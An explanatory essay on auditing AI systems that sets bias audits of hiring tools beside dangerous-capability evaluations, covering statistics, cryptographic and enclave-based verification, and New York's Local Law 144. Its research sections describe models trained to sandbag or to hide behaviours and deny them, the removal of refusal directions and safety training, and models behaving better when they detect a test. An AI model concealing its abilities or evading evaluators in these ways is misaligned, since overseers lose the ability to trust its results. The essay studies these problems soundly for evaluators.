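$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where 0.84 is the value for 80% power. For rates of 50% and 40% this gives about 385 per group. For 50% and 45% it gives about 1,560, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the sample. The impact ratio contains none of this information: it is 0.8 whether the groups have 100 members or 10,000.

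The sample an auditor needs depends on the error rates themselves as well as the gap between them. If the rates are 1% and 11%, also ten points apart, about 85 people per group are enough, since rates near zero vary less by chance. *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026) bases a measure of bias on the sample size an auditor would need to detect the difference.

An employer with 60 applicants can't produce 770, but auditors of language models can write as many test cases as their budget allows and pair them so that only the trait of interest changes. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) used 766 to 2,500 pairs of inputs for each trait or concept it tested and reported 52 biases, averaging 3.4 percentage points. Even so, the 95% confidence intervals excluded zero for only 35 of the 52.

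### Three hundred failures in a row

Now suppose a model attempts the network break-in 300 times and never finds the string. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of 300 failures is $(1-p)^{300}$. The evaluator looks for the largest $p$ that would still produce this result 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx 0.01$$

If a model fails all 300 attempts at a task, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 1%. This uses the "rule of three", an approximation that divides 3 by the number of attempts. A bound of 0.1% would take about 3,000 straight failures. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the warning behind this rule to medical statistics, where Hanley and Lippman-Hand pointed out in 1983 that seeing no complications does not justify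 concluding that there is no risk.

Even 1% may be too high if an attacker can keep trying. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) similarly notes that large-scale use can make an unlikely event certain to happen eventually.

The bound also depends on the attempts being independent. A model that fails a task once will probably fail it again for the same reason, so ten attempts at each of 30 tasks provide less evidence about hacking ability than 300 independent attempts would.

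When a harm is very rare, an auditor learns little from a test that finds none. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a test of 520 trials, which a model passes if it produces no harmful output. By the paper's figures, a model that causes harm once in 1,000 trials would pass 59% of the time and one that causes harm half as often would pass 77% of the time, so passing barely helps an auditor tell the two apart.

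The network task is also only one stage of an attack. According to *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), failure-free tests of separate stages bound the risk of the whole attack only if the evaluator adds a model of how far a failed attempt sets the attacker back. An attacker who can retry each stage has a much better chance of success than one who has to start again from the beginning.

But the most serious limit is that the 1% bound applies only to this model, on this task, with these tools and instructions. Better elicitation might raise the success rate to 50%, and a different network might be easier. Another 3,000 failures with the old set-up wouldn't rule out either possibility. A bias auditor has a milder version of this problem. Next year's applicants may differ from this year's, but the auditor can sample from a real population of applicants, whereas nobody has a list of all possible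 elicitation methods from which to draw 300 at random.

### Trials that compare two groups

Some capability evaluations use the bias auditor's formula unchanged. In an uplift trial, one group of people attempts a task with an AI model and another attempts it without the model, or with a different one. The evaluator compares the two groups' success rates, as in the hiring audit. If 5% of novices complete a laboratory procedure without a model and 10% complete it with one, the trial needs about 430 people per group for 80% power. Recruiting these people and supervising them in a laboratory costs far more than collecting applicant records.

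*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) was underpowered, possibly because the protocols proved much harder for novices than expert judgment and pilot tests had indicated. When few people in either group succeed, it is hard to detect a difference between the groups.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller trial, without laboratory work, in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The aim was to test whether Beam helped them more than an existing model, Kimi K3. Reflection cited the small sample and a significant outlier, and concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices. Low scores on the trial's 14-part rubric might support that conclusion, but the small sample doesn't, because it makes a real effect harder to detect.

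Reflection seems right to treat the trial as one piece of evidence among several. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing uplift estimates from written tests with those from laboratories, and recommends separate results for different kinds of users. Bias auditors face the same trade-off when they break results down by race and sex together, because the results for each subgroup are more informative but come from fewer people.

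A demanding standard of proof can make an audit more likely to miss a real effect. *CleanScore* (2026), which tests whether models have an advantage on the public form of benchmark questions, tried its method on simulated data with a planted ten-point advantage. With 200 audited questions, the main confidence interval detected the advantage in 96% of audits on one benchmark and 100% on another. The full rule, designed to prevent false accusations, detected it in 5% and 11%. An auditor in either field who reports finding nothing should also report what effects the test could have detected.

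Bias audits and dangerous-capability evaluations can therefore use the same statistics, and even the same code, to compare two groups. The mathematics behind the bound on repeated failures also applies to both, but showing that evaluators tried hard enough requires a separate argument.

### Whether a test measures what its name claims

A large sample can make an estimate precise even when the test measures the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about what the test is named after. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers wanted to measure traits such as personality that they could not observe directly.

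Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem of the kind social scientists have long worked on. They separate four levels: the broad concept with all its meanings, an explicit definition, the instruments that apply the definition, and the resulting measurements. Their main example is text that demeans social groups. An evaluator chooses the groups and lists the linguistic patterns to count, such as comparing people to animals, and annotators then count them. If the list leaves out common slurs, the fault is in the definition, and hiring more annotators won't correct it.

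The Bias Benchmark for QA, or BBQ, is a widely used test of whether language models rely on stereotypes. An item in its style might mention a grandfather and his grandson at a phone shop and ask which of them was confused by the phone. The choices are the grandfather, the grandson and "unknown". If the text doesn't say who was confused, "unknown" is correct. A second version adds that fact, and the model should then use it to answer. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) reports that BBQ has 58,492 items and that a bias score near zero indicates neutrality. But a model that picks people at random would also score near zero, so BBQ reports accuracy too.

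Different tests of the same thing should agree (convergent validity), and a test should agree less with tests of other things (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats these two requirements as the core of construct validity. *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (2025) compared models' bias scores on BBQ, a multiple-choice test, with bias in text that the same models wrote. The scores had no detectable relationship in English and a slightly negative one in Korean, so BBQ showed poor convergent validity. A good BBQ score is therefore weak evidence that a model will write even-handed references for job applicants, and even weaker evidence that a hiring tool built on that model will select men and women at similar rates.

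*ABC-Bench* (2026), which presents a benchmark of biological capabilities, recommends testing models as agents with access to tools, on tasks that match individual steps in a pathway to harm. This makes the link between score and danger easier to inspect than a biology quiz would. But the tasks also have to avoid spreading hazardous information, so evaluators measure abilities that could contribute to harm and infer from them how dangerous the model is.

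That inference can fail. The novice trial found a gap between how well models did on benchmarks and how useful they were to beginners in a laboratory. This doesn't show that the benchmarks overstate the danger in general. The trial used models from mid-2025, and according to its report, people will probably get better at getting help from them. An expert may also already be able to use answers that a novice can't.

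These weaknesses are common. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About 53% offered evidence of construct validity. Among the benchmarks that defined what they were measuring, almost half used a contested definition.

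The review's checklist would work for either kind of test: define the phenomenon, measure only that, and sample representative tasks. But it has to be filled in separately for each kind, by different people. Members of the groups concerned can help define demeaning text, while listing the steps towards making a pathogen needs virologists.

### Choosing what to ask

An outside auditor often has black-box access to a model and no applicant records. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) introduced a theory of how many queries an auditor with black-box access needs. In the paper, the auditor knows the population of applicants but not the model, and wants to estimate the difference between two groups' selection rates to within $\epsilon$. Random queries work, but the number needed grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving the margin of error takes four times as many.

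Choosing queries carefully can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose the auditor knows that a tool advances everyone above some cut-off on a test scored from 0 to 1,000. The auditor asks about a score of 500, then 250 or 750 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the range until finding the cut-off in about ten queries. The auditor can then calculate each group's selection rate from its known distribution of scores.

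This works only because the auditor knew what kind of rule to look for, and a large language model has no simple cut-off to find. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proves that the number of queries must grow with the complexity of the possible differences between groups, even when the model's owner is honest.

Yan and Zhang also ask for a stronger guarantee, that the estimate will stay accurate even if the company later changes its model without changing any answer the auditor saw. Random sampling doesn't provide this. In their worst case, the true gap between groups could change by up to 50 percentage points after an accurate audit.

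So an auditor has two questions to answer: what the tested system does, and whether it is the system in use. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) treats them as logically distinct, since a company could misrepresent a system that is in fact fair. Nobody has to be dishonest for the systems to differ, either. Developers put instructions, filters and tools around a model before selling it as a chatbot. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) includes BBQ among the tests it used to compare the chatbot with the version programmers can query directly. (Its random sample of 200 BBQ items happened to contain only two about religion, too few to conclude anything about religious bias.)

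Capability evaluators have the same problem with updates, and they also create a deliberate mismatch when they test a helpful-only model instead of the deployed one. Query theory helps them less than it helps bias auditors. Yan and Zhang say their algorithm could estimate other properties of a model, and a refusal rate over a fixed set of requests would be a natural one. But the highest ability anyone could elicit isn't an average over a known set of inputs, so there is no population to sample.

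### Proving a result without showing the model

Cryptography can link a test result to a particular model while keeping the model secret. Researchers developed many of these methods for fairness audits.

*Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues, 2018) proposes a way for a company and a regulator to check a model for unequal outcomes without either of them learning anyone's race or sex. Each person splits the sensitive value into two shares. To share the value 1 using single digits, she might pick 6 at random, then send 6 to the regulator and 5 to the company. The shares add up to 11, whose last digit is 1, but either share alone is a random digit. The real protocol uses much larger numbers. The company and regulator then compute the fairness test jointly on the shares, and the method is safe as long as they don't collude. If the model passes, the regulator keeps a digital fingerprint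 of it. Someone who is later refused a mortgage can ask the regulator to check that the certified model would have made the same decision.

This could matter under the EU's new Article 4a, which requires companies to withhold sensitive data from other parties. It is an open legal question whether sending a regulator an unreadable share would comply.

Later systems mostly use zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement without revealing why it is true. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, intended theirs for accuracy, bias and safety tests alike. It works as follows:

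1. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights.
2. It runs the model on the test inputs.
3. For each output, it computes a proof that a model with that fingerprint produced it.
4. Anyone can check the proofs, usually within seconds, and add up the score.
5. A user can later demand a proof that the same model produced a particular answer.

Step 3 takes the most computation, because the developer has to prove that every arithmetic operation in the model was done correctly. For language models, the systems below need a proof for each token (a word or piece of a word).

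| System | What it proves | Parameters in the model | Time to prove |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof* | Similar people get similar decisions | 130 | Several minutes |
| South and colleagues | A language model's output | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds per token |
| Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FairZK* | A limit on the gap between groups | 47 million | 343 seconds |
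| Chen, Tang and Kang (2025), in *ZKTorch* | A language model's output | 7 billion | About 2,646 seconds per token |

Zhang and colleagues got their speed, on a laptop, by proving only the calculation of an upper limit on the gap between groups, rather than individual decisions. They calculate this limit from the model's weights and summary facts about the population. The limit is very loose. For one neural network, the actual gap in selection rates was 0.138 and the proved limit was 98, although no gap can exceed 1. They suggest using the limit as a score for comparing models of the same design, but it does not yet prove that a tool treats groups similarly.

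The proving time per token that *DiFR* (2025) reports for Chen and colleagues affects the two kinds of test very differently. A BBQ answer is one letter, so proving 200 answers one after another would take about six days. If each of the 300 break-in attempts produced 10,000 tokens, proving them all this way would take about 250 years. Developers can compute proofs in parallel to save time, but the computers still have to be paid for.

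*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a system designed for a model with 671 billion parameters. The system's proofs stay the same size however large the model is, which mainly helps the person checking them. *Beyond Training* (2026) still rates the technique as needing research and development, with costs at frontier scale orders of magnitude too high for commercial use. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a lighter protocol that takes milliseconds but replaces the usual cryptographic assumptions with weaker ones about how distinguishable models are.

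### Sealed hardware

The more practical route is a secure enclave, a part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's operator can't read it. First, in a step called attestation, the chip signs a fingerprint of the software running inside, and both parties compare it with the fingerprint of the software they agreed on. The developer then loads the model and the evaluator loads the test. The enclave runs the test and releases the agreed results.

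Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, considered enclaves the most promising way to keep models and data private, but did not know whether they could handle models with billions of parameters. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, soon ran one with 8 billion, in compressed form. They used 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarisation and toxic output. Their enclave had no graphics processor, so it was about 100 times slower than an ordinary set-up with one. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12. (Their headline figure of 21.7 times the cost matches the same test on an ordinary processor *without* the enclave.)

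Newer hardware removes most of that penalty. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that Nvidia's confidential graphics processors add under 7% overhead for an 8-billion-parameter model and almost none for a 70-billion-parameter model. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes encrypted links between processors, which large models need.

In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (November 2026) reported what they believe is the first such test of one organisation's proprietary frontier-class model on another's private benchmark. A 2024 pilot with the UK's AI safety institute and Anthropic had used only the old, public GPT-2 model and five test items. The new test ran Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts from the unused reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, and staff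 of the nonprofit evaluator AVERI judged the outputs. The prompts covered hate speech as well as cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear hazards.

This is good evidence that bias audits and dangerous-capability evaluations can share all of the hardware, since the enclave works the same way whatever the prompts are about. It is weaker evidence about the audits and evaluations themselves, because checking for hate speech doesn't compare outcomes between groups, as a bias audit does, and asking a model for hazardous material isn't the same as working for weeks to bring out its full ability, as a dangerous-capability evaluation may require.

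The evaluator still had to trust Google a good deal. Some of the model's code was proprietary, and AVERI could not inspect all of it. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation on Google's cloud. More generally, users have to trust the chip makers, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) found important parts of Nvidia's design largely undocumented.

Trask and colleagues put the enclave's computing overhead below 5% and say that the main obstacle is now the human work of legal agreements and code review. This work will probably burden capability evaluators more than bias auditors, because both parties must approve code before it runs under this system. A bias auditor can get a fixed test approved and run it once, but capability evaluators improve their set-up as they watch the model fail, and each change to the code would need approval.

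## Experiments on access and testing methods

A secure enclave makes it less risky for a developer to give auditors deeper access, but whether that access would help them find more problems is a separate question. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that it would, for both bias and dangerous capabilities. Researchers have since tested this claim, often on systems whose faults they knew in advance, and the results have been mixed.

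### The argument of 2024

The 2024 paper is a review. It does not compare auditors with different access to the same system, but some of its claims rest on other researchers' experiments. In image recognition, attackers who can see inside a model calculate which pixels to change to make it fail, which works much better than unguided search. Some of the most effective attacks on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2 were prompts that researchers had computed on an open model. Other researchers found that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples could undo a language model's safety training almost entirely. In a capability evaluation, a refusal can therefore hide an ability that a little training would bring back.

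The experimental evidence on bias was mostly about training data. Researchers who could inspect widely used datasets found hateful and child-abuse-related material that others had overlooked. For a model's internals, Casper and colleagues offered a hypothetical case in which an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal signals whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than harmless sample conversations.

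Other claims rest on analogy. The paper compares black-box testing to judging software without reading its source code, but programmers write source code for people to read, and nobody can yet read a large model's weights that way. To show that deep access can be secure, the paper cites nuclear inspectors, who visit facilities in person, and financial auditors, who sign confidentiality clauses and follow independence rules. These precedents are good evidence that outsiders can keep secrets, but not that knowing the secrets would help an auditor find more bias or more hacking ability. The paper also concedes that some black-box attacks on language models, including manually written prompts, are competitive with white-box ones.

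### Bias audits with incomplete data

In a bias audit of a hiring tool, access to the records usually matters more than access to the model. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated audits with three levels of access. They trained one model to predict which of about 25,800 people on parole in Georgia would reoffend within three years, and another to predict who had public health insurance in New York. They measured each model's gap between racial groups on good data, then gave a simulated auditor something worse:

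- totals only, meaning how many correct and incorrect predictions of each kind the model made for each group
- individual records with the model's predictions
- individual records without predictions, so that the auditor had to build a copy of the model

The totals worked surprisingly well. An organisation could add random noise to them to protect people's privacy, and the auditor would still reach the right conclusion unless the noise was very heavy or the sample small. Audits using individual records went wrong more easily. When the true gap was 7 percentage points, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people would have led the auditor to conclude that the parole model disadvantaged white people when it disadvantaged Black people. With samples of 500, it was 25%. Leaving out a single important variable could also mislead an auditor who had to query the model. In the parole case, an auditor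 who had to rebuild the model needed about 2.6 times as much data for a reliable result.

So an auditor may learn more from accurate totals than from incomplete records, at least about a gap the auditor already knew to look for. (Totals by race don't help an auditor who later wonders about Black women in particular.)

### Models that hide what they can do

Capability evaluators have to worry about sandbagging, in which a model conceals its abilities during a test. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a contest to see whether evaluators could detect it. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform under certain conditions. Another team had to identify those two.

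In the first round, the searching team had 160 person-hours but could not train the models. It judged one of the five correctly, and the only model it was confident about deploying was a sandbagger. In the second round, it had another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and it judged two of the five correctly, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

The experiment had better results for recovering hidden ability than for detecting it. Training on a single correct answer from the test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, which makes it a poor way to detect sandbagging. But a capability evaluator wants the highest score the model can reach and can often ignore why the score was low before. Time was also limited, and the team never tried this training on the task where the second sandbagger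 was underperforming. Taylor and colleagues think it would probably have caught the model.

Methods that read or edit internal signals have had partial success. In the contest, detectors that read these signals did better than people reading transcripts, but they raised false alarms, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that such detectors vary by model and generalise poorly across types of deception. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes an edit to internal signals that matched fine-tuning at recovering hidden ability in test models. The edit requires an honest model for comparison, which an evaluator of a new frontier model may not have.

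Some direct evidence also suggests that white-box tests are useful even when customers will only type prompts. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) found that the success of some attacks on a model's internals correlates with the success of prompt-based attacks that the researchers had held back.

Both sandbagging models in the contest were versions of one open model, Llama 3.3 70B, trained to underperform. A frontier model that hid an ability without being trained to might be much harder to restore to full performance, but it might also be easier to catch if it wrote out its plan.

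### When more tools make an investigator worse

The widest comparison of tools, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, to test 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours and was also trained not to confess it. The investigator questioned each version 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the behaviour per run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

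With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58% by having a helper model write many varied openings of texts for the target to continue. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points on those with the strongest training against confession. The worst tool, which pushes a model's internal signals towards honesty, cut the overall rate to 22.3%. It often led models to admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort on those.

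This counts against the 2024 argument but doesn't refute it. White-box access includes everything that black-box access allows, so a sensible auditor could ignore an unhelpful tool. The investigator in this experiment didn't, but a more capable one might. The experiment shows that access alone isn't enough, because someone also has to turn raw internal signals into something an auditor can use.

One of the hidden behaviours resembles a bias between groups. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers, and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely noticed this through chat, and none of the white-box tools helped. It succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the model's training, when it used a black-box tool that made the model write the *user's* messages. The model invented users from Anthropic, and the investigator then compared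 how the model treated people from different companies. The same tool also worked on behaviours unrelated to groups, which is fair evidence that bias auditors and safety researchers can both use it without changes.

### Race and sex inside a hiring model

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) applied methods from research on model internals to an ordinary bias problem. They asked language models to decide which applicants for IT jobs should get an interview. The CVs were real, but the researchers changed the names and pronouns so that the same CV appeared to come from a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias, and the main results are averages over the four.

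The warnings seemed to work in a simple version of the task, where the gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates was under about 2 percentage points in four open models. Then the researchers added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the location and text about its culture from Meta's careers page. The gap in one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 points to 11. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they could answer only yes or no. Asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across all the tests, the average gap reached 12 points.

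Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. The researchers suspected that the diversity language in Meta's text was causing the gaps, but removing it made little difference.

These gaps are large enough to matter in a bias audit. Mistral's average interview rate with realistic details was about 40%. If that figure and the 11-point gap come from the same runs, the model selected roughly 45% of Black candidates and 34% of white ones, an impact ratio of about 0.76. An auditor who tested only the simple version would have found almost no gap.

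Reading the models' explanations would not have helped either. Karvonen and Marks searched them for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found none that gave race or sex as a reason. They also found none when they looked more closely at 63 CVs on which changing the apparent race or sex changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision. In one example the model accepted "Tamika Williams" because her skills from government work were transferable, and rejected "Todd Baker", with the same CV, partly because his experience was mainly in government and the military.

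They suggest that a model can easily invent a plausible reason for a decision about a CV, but may need the steps it writes down to complete a hard task. If so, a model's written reasoning is probably more useful to someone testing whether it can carry out a long cyberattack than to a bias auditor.

The remedy works on the model's internal signals, which are long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these signals over texts about Black people and over texts about white people. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction $u$ that tracks race. For any signal $v$, the product $\langle v,u\rangle$ measures how far $v$ lies along that direction, and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. The edit replaces $v$ with

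$$v'=v-(\langle v,u\rangle-b)\,u$$

If, for example, Black candidates average 3 along this direction and white candidates average 7, the edit sets everyone to 5 and leaves the rest of the signal unchanged. The researchers did the same for sex, in every layer of the model and for every token.

With the edit, the gaps in the open models fell below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. The researchers had found the directions using short invented scenarios, yet the edit worked on real CVs, even when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni network at a historically Black university, such as Howard, or a mainly white one, such as Georgetown. This makes it more likely that the directions capture something about race and not just a list of names.

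As a side effect, the edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. In tests with realistic details, it also raised the average interview rate of one model, Gemma-3 12B, from 53.5% to 67%. The paper attributes such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but closing a 12-point gap between two equal groups by raising the lower one would add only 6 points to the average, not 13.5. The edit probably raised this model's interview rates for everybody.

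Karvonen and Marks needed only black-box access to find the bias, but this method of reducing it required access to the models' internals. They also tried to predict from the internals which models would be biased. They saw a suggestive pattern, but had too few models and too many possible analyses to conclude much. The study is therefore stronger evidence for using white-box access to reduce bias than for using it to audit models.

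Safety researchers use similar techniques. Erasing a "refusal" direction from a model makes it stop refusing, and some deception detectors look for a direction in the model's internal signals. But each use needs its own examples and direction, so knowing where a model represents race doesn't tell anyone where it represents deception. Samuel Marks co-authored the hiring study as well as the sandbagging contest and AuditBench.

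The edit has been tested this way only once, on four open models with 12 to 27 billion parameters. It is unknown whether it would work on a frontier model. A developer could find out, but an outside auditor probably couldn't, because outside evaluators are often restricted to black-box access, according to Charnock and colleagues.

### One program for many behaviours

The researchers in the hiring study built their test by hand. Since 2025, developers have released programs that automate most of this work. Anthropic published one, Petri, in October 2025. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, and an "auditor" model then talks to the model under test, playing the user and inventing the results of any tools that model calls. A "judge" model scores the transcript. The first trial covered 14 models and 111 situations. Two pages by Meridian Labs describe the current version: *Inspect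 Petri* lists more than 170 situations, and *Running Audits* lists over 35 scoring dimensions.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool to Petri. Petri looks for many kinds of troubling behaviour, while Bloom takes one behaviour, generates many situations that might provoke it, and measures how often it occurs.

| Tool | Bias behaviours | Dangerous behaviours | Check on the verdicts |
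| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Petri | None among Anthropic's main examples | Help with harmful requests, power-seeking, self-preservation | Three judge models from different companies, in version 2.0 |
| Bloom | Favouring itself over rival options, plus a trial set of political questions | Sabotage on instruction, self-preservation | Comparison with people's scores on 40 transcripts |
| AuditBench's investigator | Favouring one company's researchers | Secret geopolitical loyalties | Comparison with the behaviour the researchers had planted |

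The bias behaviours in the table don't include differences in how a model treats applicants by race or sex. A judge that reads one transcript at a time would have trouble finding such differences, because each decision in the hiring study looked reasonable by itself, and the bias appeared only when the researchers compared matched pairs. Bloom can send identical prompts to a model repeatedly, so somebody could adapt it to send pairs that differ only in the applicant's name. They would then have to replace the judge's score with a comparison of selection rates.

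These tools mostly test what a model is willing to do, so they don't measure dangerous capabilities either. If the auditor model invents the computer network, a successful break-in shows that the tested model was willing to attack, but not that the attack would work on a real machine. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports that tests with existing auditor models also understate willingness to help criminals, because the auditors either refuse to play a malicious user or fail to elicit harmful work in that role. The paper proposes a program whose auditor does play malicious users.

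The best published figure on agreement between judge models and people comes from Bloom. Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared the results with those of 11 judge models. The rank correlation was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where 1 would mean that the judge ranked the transcripts exactly as people did. This is good agreement, but the developers had refined the judge's instructions by studying those two models' mistakes. The 40 transcripts covered 12 behaviours, with only three or four for each, too few to show that the judge is reliable on any one of them. A judge could also rank transcripts perfectly while scoring them all too high, which would inflate Bloom's main measure, the share of transcripts that score at least 7 out of 10.

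A political-bias score may depend partly on which company's model wrote the test questions, because that model can introduce its own bias. When Gupta and colleagues had different models write political questions, GPT-5's were largely neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model.

Many models can also tell that they are in a test, and may behave better because of it. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) rewrote the test situations and added a filter for implausible messages. On Claude models, the two changes together produced a median drop of 47.3% in how often the target said it was being tested. However, the new version buried the opportunity to misbehave in ordinary material, so some models overlooked it, and a model that overlooks the opportunity gets the same good score as one that declines it. Version 3.0 has an add-on that, according to Anthropic,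 can run the tests with a model's real instructions and surrounding software. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) goes further and starts each test from a record of a real coding session. An equivalent test of a hiring tool would use the employer's own prompt, job advert and past applications, which an auditor could get from the employer without access to the model's internals.

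## How compulsory bias audits have worked in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of some hiring software. Employers and the auditors they hire choose most of the data and methods, whereas the researchers in those experiments chose their own. The law is probably the best-studied legal requirement to commission an AI audit, because employers must publish a summary of the results that outsiders can examine. Many of the problems that have occurred under it could also occur under a law about dangerous capabilities.

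### What an employer has to do

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies from screening candidates for a job or promotion with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website before using the tool, and must tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days in advance. These duties fall on the employer even if it bought the software. The vendor may arrange an audit for its customers to share, but the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guide *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) says it doesn't have to.

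The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The department, which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). An employer is covered if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way. An employer that gives the tool's score 30% of the weight and an interview 40% would be exempt.

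The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Asian women. For tools that score people without selecting anyone, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. This can miss differences among the top scorers. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.05/0.15, or 0.33. Gerchick and colleagues call the median unrealistic because employers set their own cut-offs.

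The law sets no pass mark and, as the department's guide confirms, requires no specific action based on the results. One of the rule's examples of a valid audit, for a tool that scores "culture fit", gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33. The example includes only 12 Asian women, 3 of whom scored above the median, so it would be weak evidence. An employer with that result could keep using the tool under Local Law 144. Discrimination law would still apply, but a different agency, the city's Commission on Human Rights, handles those complaints.

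An employer that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so an employer that used a tool every day for a year without an audit could owe up to about $546,500. A penalty that large would worry many employers if they expected the city to find out.

### What the published audits contain

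Gerchick and colleagues searched for every audit that employers, vendors and auditors had published by early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, since one report may cover several tools or jobs. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had audits they could find, while over 98% used applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report. The gap between these figures doesn't show how many companies broke the law, because some tracking software does not rank or select anyone, and the law covers only jobs with a link to the city.

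In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, always in a comparison by race or by race and sex together. Some of these low ratios may be due to chance, because an audit compares many groups and some are tiny. In one of the rule's sample tables, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. An auditor may omit the ratio for a group that, like this one, makes up less than 2% of the data, but must still publish the group's numbers and explain the omission.

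A larger problem is that readers often can't tell whose applicants an audit describes. The rule lets auditors pool records from several employers that use the same tool, even if they were hiring for different kinds of job. Suppose a large employer's tool advances 250 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women, while a small employer's copy advances 25 of 50 men and 15 of 50 women. The small employer's impact ratio is 0.6, but the pooled ratio is 0.96, and the rule lets both employers publish the pooled figure. Gerchick and colleagues found several employers, including JetBlue and Pfizer, whose reports on tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to include results from the same analyses.

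When there are too few real records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead. The department has not defined "statistically significant" or set any standards for test data. About 16% of the reports used such data, some of it worthless. In one audit, the applicants' scores came from a random-number function. Random scores will usually produce ratios near 1 in a large sample, however biased the real tool is. In another audit, the test data gave every group the same selection rate.

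Auditors also disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. The most selected group should have a ratio of exactly 1 and every other group a lower one, but 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, generally because of this disagreement.

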